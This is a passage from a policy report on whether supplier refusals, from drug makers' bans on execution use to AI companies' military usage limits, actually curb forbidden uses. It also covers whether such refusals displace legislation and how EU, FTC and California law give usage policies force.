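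Arkansas shows how a determined customer can get around a contract. The distributor McKesson sued the state, alleging that it had obtained a paralytic drug through "false pretense, trickery and bad faith". Two manufacturers supported the suit and argued that diverting medicines to prisons could leave patients without them. Arizona tried to import sodium thiopental from India in 2015, but federal authorities seized the shipment in Phoenix, according to Pharmacy Times' *State-Level Confidentiality for Compounding Pharmacies*.

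States also changed the drugs, using eight new ones after 2010 by Konrad's count. Denno (2014) studied more than 300 court cases and found procedures that differed between executions in the same state. In 2017 witnesses reported gasping, convulsions or other problems in seven of the 11 executions that used the sedative midazolam. Lethal injections had also gone wrong before the shortages, so the refusals do not explain every botched execution, but they pushed states towards untested drug combinations.

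Other states brought back older methods or adopted new ones. Tennessee authorised the electric chair as a fallback in 2014, and Utah the firing squad in 2015. Oklahoma approved nitrogen gas that year, but Alabama was the first to use it, in 2024 (AFP, *Lethal Injection, Nitrogen, Firing Squads*, 2026). Louisiana used nitrogen in March 2025 for its first execution in 15 years (Death Penalty Information Center, *DPI Year End Report 2025*). The US Supreme Court has since barred Alabama from using nitrogen on one prisoner, Jeffrey Lee, who still faces execution (Martin and Totenberg, *Supreme Court prohibits Alabama from using nitrogen gas for execution*, 2026).

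It is hard to tell from the national figures how many executions the drug makers prevented. States executed 28 people in 2015. In 2023 they executed 24, all by lethal injection, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. The 2024 total of 25 was the tenth in a row below 30. But death row had been shrinking since 2000, according to JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024), so the totals might have been low even without the drug makers' refusals. Executions then rose to 48 in 2025, according to a provisional count in Death Penalty Information Center's *The Numbers Are In*.

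Ohio offers better evidence. It had execution dates for more than two dozen prisoners, about as many as were executed nationwide in a year, but no drugs to carry them out. Suppliers' refusals therefore probably caused a large delay in the mid-2010s. By 2025 much of that effect was gone. Lethal injection remains a method of execution in 27 states (Scribner and Davis, 2026, *Christa Pike survived lethal injection. How your state carries out executions*).

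Whether the refusal worked also depends on its goal. Pfizer's stated objection was to the use of its own products in executions, and it has largely succeeded in preventing that. Reprieve wanted to end executions, so by its standard a prisoner executed with nitrogen instead of lethal injection counts as diversion. The same distinction applies to AI companies. Anthropic can keep Claude out of autonomous weapons without reducing the number of those weapons.

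The drug makers' incentives helped them keep refusing as a group. Executions need very small quantities of medicine, so a manufacturer that refused gave up almost no revenue. One that kept selling faced growing risk. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* warned the remaining suppliers that they could become states' "go-to" source and attract lawsuits and bad publicity. In military AI, by contrast, the last company willing to sell can expect a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

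### Open-weight models as the alternative supplier

If every company that sells access to a closed model refused the same use, a customer could still download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. States can similarly turn to compounding pharmacies for execution drugs that manufacturers refuse to sell. The amount of business that would move depends on how much less capable open-weight models are than closed ones.

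If the lag were six months, for example, a joint refusal by the closed suppliers could delay uses that depend on the latest models, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, by about that long. The profiling project described earlier would barely slow down, because matching phone locations to home addresses and writing short profiles does not require the best model. The agency could switch to an open-weight model as soon as it had installed one.

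Installation still takes time. An American defence office would probably not get approval to run a Chinese model on a classified network, so it would have fewer models to choose from than a private user. Any model it chose would have to go through the same security reviews that slowed the replacement of Claude, and an open-weight model may come without engineers to adapt it. But once an agency has a copy, the developer cannot withdraw it or add a new restriction, and a customer that has just had a dispute with a supplier may value that more than having a model that is a few months more advanced.

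### When a refusal binds

The formula suggests that a refusal prevents the most forbidden use when few suppliers can do the job, because those companies then hold a large share and the customer has few alternatives. High switching costs also reduce diversion, but mostly temporarily. The Pentagon's seven months were long enough to matter in a war but not in a ten-year weapons programme.

Joint action matters more than any other condition because it both raises the restricting suppliers' share and lowers diversion. The next table uses invented diversion figures for a hypothetical market of five equal suppliers, each of which enforces its ban fairly well (c = 0.9).

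| Suppliers that refuse | Share (s) | Diversion (d) | Use prevented (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 0.95 | About 1 per cent |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.9 | About 5 per cent |
| Four | 0.8 | 0.8 | About 14 per cent |
| All five | 1.0 | 0.3 | About 63 per cent |

Most of the reduction in the forbidden use comes when the last supplier refuses, because until then the customer can buy from another. Once all five refuse, the customer can turn only to open-weight models or software it builds itself. The last supplier to refuse also gives up the most, since it could have had the whole market.

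AI companies came fairly close to joint action in February 2026. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that three other laboratories were negotiating their own terms with the Pentagon while Anthropic was resisting it. On the day of Anthropic's deadline, Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. If all four companies had refused "any lawful use", the Pentagon would have had no leading American supplier. Instead, it reached an agreement with OpenAI that same day and could replace Anthropic without settling their dispute.

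Visible use helps because it lets suppliers enforce their commitments. Vials carry the manufacturer's name, so people could see that Arkansas's potassium chloride appeared to come from Hospira. Secrecy laws were effective because they hid this kind of information. A military customer does not need such a law when it runs a model on a classified network, because its use is already hidden from the developer.

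Companies that refuse together may violate competition law. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to deal with a customer can count as an illegal boycott. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies that reach the same decision separately face less legal risk, and the drug makers announced their controls one by one over several years. A shared ban on one dangerous use might also be legal, since it resembles a safety standard more than a price agreement. But AI companies that refused a military use together would have to expect scrutiny from the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law and is part of the government they had refused.

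## Do company bans help or delay legislation?

A company's ban does more for the people it protects if it leads to a statute, and less if it persuades legislators that they need not act. Economists described in 2000 how voluntary limits could prevent a law, and survey experiments later found that such limits weaken the demand for one. The effect is hard to see in facial recognition or military AI. Cities and states kept passing facial recognition bans after the companies' 2020 moratoria, and several senators proposed rules on military AI within months of Anthropic's refusal. Many of the city and state bans were soon loosened, and the leading military proposal is less strict than Anthropic's terms, but the companies' limits are probably not the main reason for either.

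### How a voluntary limit can head off a law

In the 1990s many American manufacturers began to cut pollution by more than the law required. The economist Thomas Lyon wrote in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that the sudden shift seemed "strange, if not downright suspicious". The firms may have been trying to placate campaigners for stricter rules, and *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this explanation.

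The model assumes that citizens must organise, learn the subject and lobby to get a law passed, and that they will do so only if the law would improve matters enough to justify the effort and expense. An industry can shrink that improvement by cleaning up a little on its own before they organise. Economists usually describe a similar strategy in which a firm keeps a competitor out of a market by making entry less profitable, but here the industry keeps the public out of politics by making it better off.

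Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a statute would remove 80 units of harm. A campaign for it costs citizens the equivalent of 30 units and succeeds half the time, and if it fails, any voluntary limits stay in place. If those limits already remove v units, a campaign is worth

½ × (80 − v) − 30

to the citizens. That is positive only when v is below 20, so an industry that removes 20 units of harm voluntarily will face no campaign.

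| | No voluntary limits | Limits that remove 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Do citizens campaign? | Yes | No |
| Harm removed, on average | 40 | 20 |
| Cost of campaigning | 30 | 0 |
| Citizens' net gain | 10 | 20 |

The voluntary limits remove half as much harm, yet citizens are 10 units better off because they save the cost of the campaign. The industry also gains, since it gives up 20 units instead of 40 on average. This agrees with Maxwell and colleagues' result that, under certain conditions, self-regulation leaves everyone better off once the costs of influencing policy are counted.

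The result depends on adding up the gains of people who may have little to do with each other. If the ACLU drops a campaign against police face matching, its donors save money, but a man the police arrest on a false match saves nothing and loses the protection of a statute. Only the second row of the table matters for people who would never have paid for a campaign.

The industry can also drop its limits if public interest fades and the cost of a campaign rises to 40 units, because nobody will then campaign even if the industry removes no harm. If the statute had passed while people were paying attention, the industry would have had to organise its own campaign to repeal it.

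Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of toxic chemicals, using growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. They found that firms cut their releases after membership grew. This supports the claim that firms restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it doesn't show that their restraint prevented one.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a later model that includes boycotts and runs over time. In it, self-regulation saves the cost of administering public rules but delays their arrival. Where no regulator is active, firms limit themselves to avoid or end a boycott, and the activists gain at the firms' expense. Much of the American argument about AI took place in roughly those conditions, with staff letters, shareholder resolutions and bad publicity putting pressure on companies as a boycott would.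 Under this model, the activists were right to press the companies, provided no legislature was about to act.

### Do people ask for less law?

Voluntary limits can displace a statute only if they make someone want the statute less. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that scholars had rarely asked whether private rules change what voters want, and cites one notable exception.

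*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, government officials and activists, who were reached with help from the bird conservation group Audubon. The experiments measured how learning about voluntary environmental programmes affected support for government rules on six environmental issues. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

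The result for activists and officials is more troubling, because people who have joined a conservation group or may have to draft the rule should be harder to reassure than voters, who might lose interest in a problem because they know little about it. Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019) that a firm may do more than the law requires to signal that "investment in onerous regulations is unnecessary". He suggested that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, might forestall new taxes in the same way.

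The experimental results may not carry over to AI. Survey answers have no consequences for the respondent, whereas a real activist has colleagues, funders and opponents who will point out how modest the programme is. Pollution is also an old subject with an established regulator. Some people may have first learned that police face matching was a problem from Amazon's announcement in June 2020, and the experiments did not cover issues that new.

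The finding about whole industries suggests checking how many suppliers joined a ban. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stepped back from selling facial recognition to police, but Clearview AI and the specialist suppliers did not. Similarly, in military AI, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. If the experiments are a good guide, company bans should not have displaced much legislation in either case.

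### Does the promised restraint arrive?

The worked example assumes that the industry removes all 20 units of harm it promises to remove. If it removes only five, citizens have given up their campaign for very little.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied a programme in which this seems to have happened. The American chemical industry set up Responsible Care after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety but faced no explicit penalties for falling short. King and Lenox found that members were improving more slowly than other chemical firms. They concluded that such programmes attract firms that want the reputation without the work, unless somebody can punish members that fall short.

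In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) examined when companies keep promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had made such promises. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

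Unlike chemical firms in Responsible Care, which promised to control their own pollution, AI companies with usage policies promise to control their customers' behaviour. That promise is harder to keep, but a company that refuses to sell has less room to cheat than one that has agreed to a code. The lesson about inspection applies more directly to AI companies. No regulator inspected police forces' use of Rekognition, and Short and Toffel would expect promises to slip without such inspection.

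### Facial recognition after the moratoria

Congress had shown interest in facial recognition before any company stopped selling it. At a House Oversight Committee hearing in May 2019, the Democratic chairman, Elijah Cummings, and the senior Republican, Jim Jordan, both expressed concern about police use of it, and Jordan wanted a pause, but no bill had passed by June 2020.

On 25 June 2020, two weeks after Microsoft's announcement, Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology until Congress authorised it by statute, and withheld some federal police grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar limits. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but neither chamber voted on it. Also on 25 June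 2020, the House passed a policing bill that would have kept facial recognition out of federal officers' body cameras, but the Senate did not pass it.

The bills failed under both a Republican and a Democratic Senate, and the policing bill failed mainly over other issues, such as officers' immunity from lawsuits. Police also used face matching to identify rioters after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, which made the technology easier to defend. Supporters of the displacement view could still point out that Amazon told Congress it had a year, then removed the deadline by extending its ban after the year passed.

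Unlike Congress, some cities and states banned government use of facial recognition. San Francisco and a handful of other cities did so before the company moratoria, and more places followed afterward.

| Place | What it passed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | June 2020: ban on city use | Still in force in the years that followed |
| Vermont | October 2020: moratorium on police use | 2021: exception for child sexual exploitation cases |
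| New Orleans | December 2020: ban on police use | July 2022: council allowed it for investigating violent crime |
| Virginia | 2021: local police need the legislature's prior approval | July 2022: a new law allowed it under set conditions |
| Maine | 2021: ban on most government use, with exceptions for serious crimes | Still in force in the years that followed |

Portland's two ordinances were part of the same wave. Many local politicians voted for bans in the year after the moratoria, which suggests that the moratoria had not persuaded them the problem was solved. The announcements may even have helped, because a council member could say that Amazon itself appeared not to trust the police with the product.

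The later loosening of these laws also had little to do with vendors. Murders rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and police chiefs asked for facial recognition back. After exactly a year, Virginia replaced its near-ban with an accuracy requirement, which let local police use software that had scored at least 98 per cent for true matches across all demographic groups in government tests.

Amazon's restriction, though narrowly worded, has outlasted Virginia's statute by several years, so a law is not always more durable than a company's restriction. But Virginia had to hold a public vote to change its law, and it had to write down what the police must do instead.

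### Microsoft and Washington State's law

A company can also influence legislation by helping to write it. Washington State enacted a law on government use of facial recognition on 31 March 2020, more than two months before the moratoria. Its main sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked at Microsoft at the time. Microsoft, which is based in the state, had lobbied for rules of this kind, and Brad Smith praised the law on the day the governor signed it.

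The law requires an agency to publish an accountability report before it uses the technology, test it in realistic conditions, train staff, and have a person review any decision with serious consequences for someone. The police need a warrant for continuous surveillance or real-time identification, except in emergencies. Suppliers must make their software available for independent tests of accuracy and bias, which would have been easy for a company like Microsoft that already sold access to its software over the internet.

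The ACLU of Washington opposed the bill because it wanted a moratorium. In the group's view, a moderate statute displaced a stricter one. This differs somewhat from Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which voluntary limits displace any statute at all. The statute protects citizens more than a usage policy would, because agencies have to follow the law whichever product they buy.

The state law also did not prevent stricter local rules. In June 2021 King County, which includes Seattle and Microsoft's headquarters, voted 9 to 0 to ban its offices, including the sheriff's, from using facial recognition. Voters in Bellingham, in the north of the state, approved a ban that November. The moderate state law may have satisfied the legislature, but the county and Bellingham's voters wanted stricter rules.

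Microsoft's role in Washington also complicates its later promise not to sell to police until there was a national law. The company already had a model statute, and a police moratorium was a way to press Congress for a similar law that would let it sell.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress legislates on military AI mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets policy for the armed forces. Because Congress passes it every year, members attach proposals that would not get a vote on their own.

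The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 bill on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the sections on AI largely follow a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both senior Democrats on defence, had introduced two days earlier, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the basic text. The draft would put the Defense Department's own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, and go some way to explaining it. Weapons with autonomous functions would have to:

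- allow people to supervise them, and give them a way to intervene or end an attack
- include fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- send controllers enough data to monitor what is happening
- keep records of which targets they selected and why

The commander in the earlier example could still release forty drones over a desert for six hours. But there would need to be a way to call them off, and an investigator could later read why each one attacked. Under the department's current directive, the commander's judgment at the moment of release might be enough.

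The draft would also write the department's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, the department would need rules on testing and human oversight before it built prototypes. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two thirds, so it may do little of this checking.

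The committee still urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists among its reforms permission to create a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

Several Democrats had introduced bills that differ from the committee's draft. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would forbid the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, while the committee's draft forbids AI only in a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also introduced bills, and the committee took substantial parts of Kelly's, which he introduced with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. On domestic surveillance, the committee's draft is less specific than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

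Senate Democrats then blocked the bill in July over the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, mostly on party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of open friction between Congress and the Pentagon over the war and the firing of senior officers.

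By early October the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the bill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still asking for strong guardrails in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). The committee's AI rules are therefore a proposal, and House negotiators can trade them away for something they care about more.

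Suppliers' rights over what they sell are part of the same negotiation. The Chamber complains that both versions would presume that the government may use delivered technical data for any government purpose unless the contractor proves otherwise. That dispute is mostly about things like repair manuals, not what an AI model may do. Still, one part of the bill Congress is considering could weaken suppliers' control, while another would set some of the limits that a supplier had tried to set by contract.

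### Did Anthropic's refusal put the matter on the agenda?

Anthropic's public refusal probably helped legislation, because it gave members of Congress a concrete disagreement to settle. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2026 that some lawmakers, faced with the dispute, wanted Congress to set rules for the Pentagon's use of AI and autonomous weapons. A burst of Senate bills followed in June, which a Pentagon contract would not normally have prompted.

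However, parts of the committee's draft are older than the dispute. In 2023, members of both parties proposed the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, and the phrase about human judgment comes from the department's directive. The school in Minab was hit on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth moved against Anthropic, so a senator who proposed rules on targeting that spring might have been thinking of either event or both.

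Anthropic's refusal also seems to have affected whether Congress would act more than what it would do. The committee's draft would allow autonomous weapons under certain conditions and includes comparatively little about surveillance, so it is closer to the Pentagon's position than to Anthropic's.

The draft would still matter to a department that buys on "any lawful use" terms, because a statutory duty to keep targeting records would apply to every supplier's model, including models from companies that never asked for limits on use.

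Voluntary limits had little chance to displace legislation in this case, because they can reassure legislators only while they look likely to last, and the government was showing that they would not. OpenAI's agreement is more likely to have had that effect. A senator who read that the Pentagon had accepted terms against tracking Americans might reasonably have put less effort into a surveillance clause, though there is no public evidence that any senator did.

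### What the two cases can't settle

The moratoria covered the whole United States, so researchers had no states where Amazon kept selling to the police to compare with the rest. A better test would compare later bills in places where a supplier's limits applied with those in places where they didn't. Nobody seems to have done this for AI.

Comparing industries could make company bans appear to encourage laws even if every ban made a law slightly less likely. If Maxwell and colleagues are right, companies restrain themselves most when they think a law is coming, so a researcher would find more legislation on technologies with company bans than on those without.

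Facial recognition and military AI are also both cases that people noticed. Company bans would displace legislation most effectively in cases that gave reporters no reason to write about them, such as when a company quietly announced a limit and a legislator dropped an idea for a bill. The two disputes can show that company bans do not always prevent legislation, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often bans prevent it.

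### Federal preemption, and what it would leave to company terms

Malhotra and colleagues use "preempt" for the political effect this report calls displacement. Legal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, does not depend on a change in opinion, so a state could still want its AI statute but be unable to enforce it.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Supporters then tried to put preemption of state AI laws into the fiscal 2026 defence bill. President Trump backed it, but it met strong resistance from both parties and the compromise text left it out, MeriTalk reported. The Republican senator Josh Hawley called it "a terrible provision", according to a news report reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025).

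In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the effect depends on judges and Congress. The order also told the drafters to exempt some state laws, including those on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

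That exception would matter a good deal for facial recognition. If Congress passed a similar law that also covered city ordinances, Portland's rule for its own bureaus would probably survive because it governs what the city buys and uses, but its rule for private businesses might not. If the business rule fell and the federal law did not replace it, a Portland supermarket that wanted to scan its customers' faces would have to satisfy only general privacy and consumer law and the software supplier's terms, and it could choose a supplier whose terms allowed scanning.

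Military AI would change much less, since states have no power to regulate how the Pentagon fights or gathers intelligence in the first place.

Preemption could also make displacement easier. In the worked example, citizens would campaign for a statute if the industry did nothing, because they had an even chance of winning. Suppose they had that chance in a state legislature, and Congress then barred state laws on the subject, leaving them a one-in-four chance of winning a federal statute. A campaign would then bring 20 units on average and cost 30, so citizens would not campaign, and the industry would no longer need to offer them anything.

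## How can law give company restrictions force?

A legislature can attach legal consequences to suppliers' lists of forbidden uses instead of writing its own. The European Union's AI Act, American deception law and a California statute all do this to some extent. They mainly govern what a supplier says about its restrictions, or who is responsible when a customer ignores them. None would do much to stop a model from being used in a secret surveillance programme, because European law excludes national security and the American laws mostly punish false statements.

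### Ruling out high-risk uses in Europe

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone is creditworthy. The provider must manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

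Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and contracts. A chatbot sold for drafting letters is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it to sort job applications. A provider can therefore stay out of the high-risk category by forbidding such uses.

The restriction also limits what a supplier owes when a customer ignores it. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The original supplier must normally give that customer technical documentation, describe known failures and allow access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has made clear that customers may not turn the system into a high-risk one.

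Excluding a use in the terms of service may not be enough to earn these benefits. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), regulators would treat a system presented as useful for almost anything as high-risk unless the supplier consistently excluded high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms would not help a supplier whose examples or advertising promoted the excluded use. Even final guidelines would not bind a court.

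Suppose that in early 2028 a recruitment agency in Lyon subscribes to a general-purpose assistant. The supplier's usage policy forbids using the assistant for hiring decisions, and its website advertises it only for writing and research. The agency connects the assistant to its inbox and has it score every CV from 1 to 100.

1. The assistant was not high-risk when the supplier sold it, because the supplier had excluded such uses everywhere it described the product.
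2. Scoring job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The agency has changed the assistant's intended purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) likewise concludes that a user who puts a general-purpose system to high-risk use may take on the provider's duties.
3. The agency must now write the risk assessment and documentation, arrange human oversight and complete the conformity assessment.
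4. It asks the supplier for test results and known failures, and the supplier lawfully refuses.
5. The agency probably can't complete the assessment without them. If it carries on regardless, the national regulator can order it to stop and fine it.

If the supplier's website had featured a satisfied customer who used the assistant to sort CVs, the supplier's exclusion would probably fail under the draft guidelines, making the supplier itself the provider of a high-risk system.

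This arrangement partly makes up for weak contract enforcement, since a regulator can act even if the supplier never notices the breach. But Article 25 does more for the supplier than for the job applicants. It does not require the supplier to look for customers who break the rule, and an agency that can complete the paperwork without the supplier's help may keep scoring CVs. If the supplier withholds the documents, applicants could even be worse off, because an agency that goes ahead anyway will know less about how the assistant fails.

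Another paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or tool for it. It makes no exception for suppliers that prohibited the use. A supplier that refuses could answer that it never agreed to supply anything for CV scoring, and a court may have to decide how to reconcile the two rules.

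### Documented policies and outright bans

The AI Act also lets regulators ask for a company's usage policy. *Article 53* requires companies that make general-purpose models to give information to businesses that build on them, and *Annex XII* lists "the acceptable use policies applicable" among the minimum contents. Companies must also include these policies in the file they keep for the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body.

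This helps a business that would otherwise learn of a restriction only after building its product. It does not limit what the policy can permit, so a company that allows almost everything complies by saying so. Article 53 also does not require a company to enforce its own restrictions.

Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risks". The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model. A developer that adds a long list of forbidden uses may therefore lose the exemption, so the Act could mildly discourage restrictions on the models that are hardest to control.

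The Act forbids some practices, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet. In its February 2025 guidelines on these bans, the Commission expects suppliers to exclude the forbidden practices in their terms of use and to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Such a restriction repeats the law, so deleting it would not make the practice legal.

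The Act's newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, gives usage policies more weight than the rest of the Act does. It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a supplier breaks the law if it sells a system meant to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

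The regulation's preamble lists "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards, along with filters, refusal training and abuse detection. But the safeguards must demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, so a prohibition that nobody enforces is unlikely to be enough. Stable Diffusion's developer forbade such images but sued no one for making them. A company that released a similar generator today would have to show that it had done more, although under the preamble, open release affects which corrections are reasonable.

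The same regulation lets the AI Office make a company's commitments binding during an investigation, then impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover if the company breaks them. The Office must publish these decisions, so outsiders could see what the company had promised. This power covers only some systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

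| Rule in the AI Act | Role of the supplier's terms | Dates as they stand in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | Guidelines expect the terms to exclude them | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on sexual images made without consent | Terms count as one safeguard among several | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Article 53, general-purpose models | The supplier must document its usage policy | New models since 2 August 2025, older ones from 2 August 2027; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
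| Article 25, change to high-risk use | A clear exclusion frees the supplier from helping | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products |

Article 25 will apply later than originally planned because standards and national regulators were not ready. Until December 2027, the Lyon agency would be constrained only by its supplier and by existing data protection and discrimination law.

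### Military and intelligence customers

The AI Act does not cover AI systems used only for defence or national security. In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Constantin (2026) concludes that a European laboratory that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, with "no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to".

The EU AI Act gives Anthropic's two prohibitions no support. If a European intelligence agency used a model to profile a city, Article 25 would not make the agency a provider or require it to document anything, because the Act exempts national security. A police force that did the same in an ordinary criminal investigation would normally fall within the Act, because policing is not exempt. European defence procurement rules let a buyer exclude a company it finds too unreliable for the state's security, but the company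 can ask for a review.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

American law has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but it forbids companies to deceive their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against a statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, without having to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

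The agency applied this rule to Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched it on, but that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Under a settlement that became final in 2021, Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

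Everalbum broke a promise about its own conduct. A usage policy mostly describes what customers may do, so a customer's breach does not by itself mean the supplier deceived anyone. The supplier faces more legal risk if it advertises a ban while knowingly allowing the use. Amazon's June 2020 announcement referred to "police use", but its service terms soon covered only criminal investigations. To bring a case over that difference, the FTC would have to show that customers reasonably understood the announcement more broadly than the terms and that it affected what they bought. Retail shoppers probably didn't care, but a charity choosing a cloud provider might have.

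Deception law does not oblige a company to keep a policy forever. Google could delete its weapons pledge as long as it stopped claiming to have one. But the FTC has objected when companies apply a new policy to information they collected under an old one. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold reading kits, after the company rented out customers' details despite a promise not to, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the change to people who had already signed up. This reasoning helps customers who gave something up in reliance on the promise, unlike the people in an intelligence agency's profiles, who gave the supplier nothing and may never have heard of its policy.

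The FTC also chooses its cases, and the president appoints its commissioners, so it seems unlikely to pursue an AI company for giving the Pentagon more freedom than the company's published policy promised. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and may be more willing, but a company can protect itself from both federal and state enforcement by promising less.

### California's disclosure law

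California requires some AI companies to make safety promises that the state can enforce. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Each company therefore writes much of the rule itself, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

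The requirements for usage policies are weaker. A developer releasing a new model must publish "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". The words "generally applicable" probably exclude terms negotiated with one customer, so Anthropic could list its public policy without mentioning the looser version for military users.

The law's ban on false statements is narrower still, covering a developer's claims about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

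The law could apply to a developer's false claim that nobody could use its model to make nerve gas, but a false claim that it never let agencies profile Americans would not be about catastrophic risk. The attorney general might argue that a large developer's published list of restrictions violated the law because it was inaccurate, but the text does not clearly support that argument. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, and no part of the statute applies where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

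Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The exemption is sensible for predictions about a new technology, but it also gives a company a defence if it was wrong about its safeguards and had reasonable grounds for what it said.

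### What a stronger statute could add

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A legislature could extend this duty to usage policies and require the notice before a change takes effect. Under such a rule, OpenAI's staff and customers could have objected before the company removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024.

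A duty to give advance notice should apply only when a company loosens a limit, because a company that discovers its model helps people make poisons should be able to forbid that use the same day. Companies and critics will disagree about which changes loosen a limit, as they did when OpenAI called its rewrite a clarification, so the law could require companies to publish the old and new wording side by side. For confidential government terms, companies could publish a count of exceptions by type, which would reveal less than the contracts themselves.

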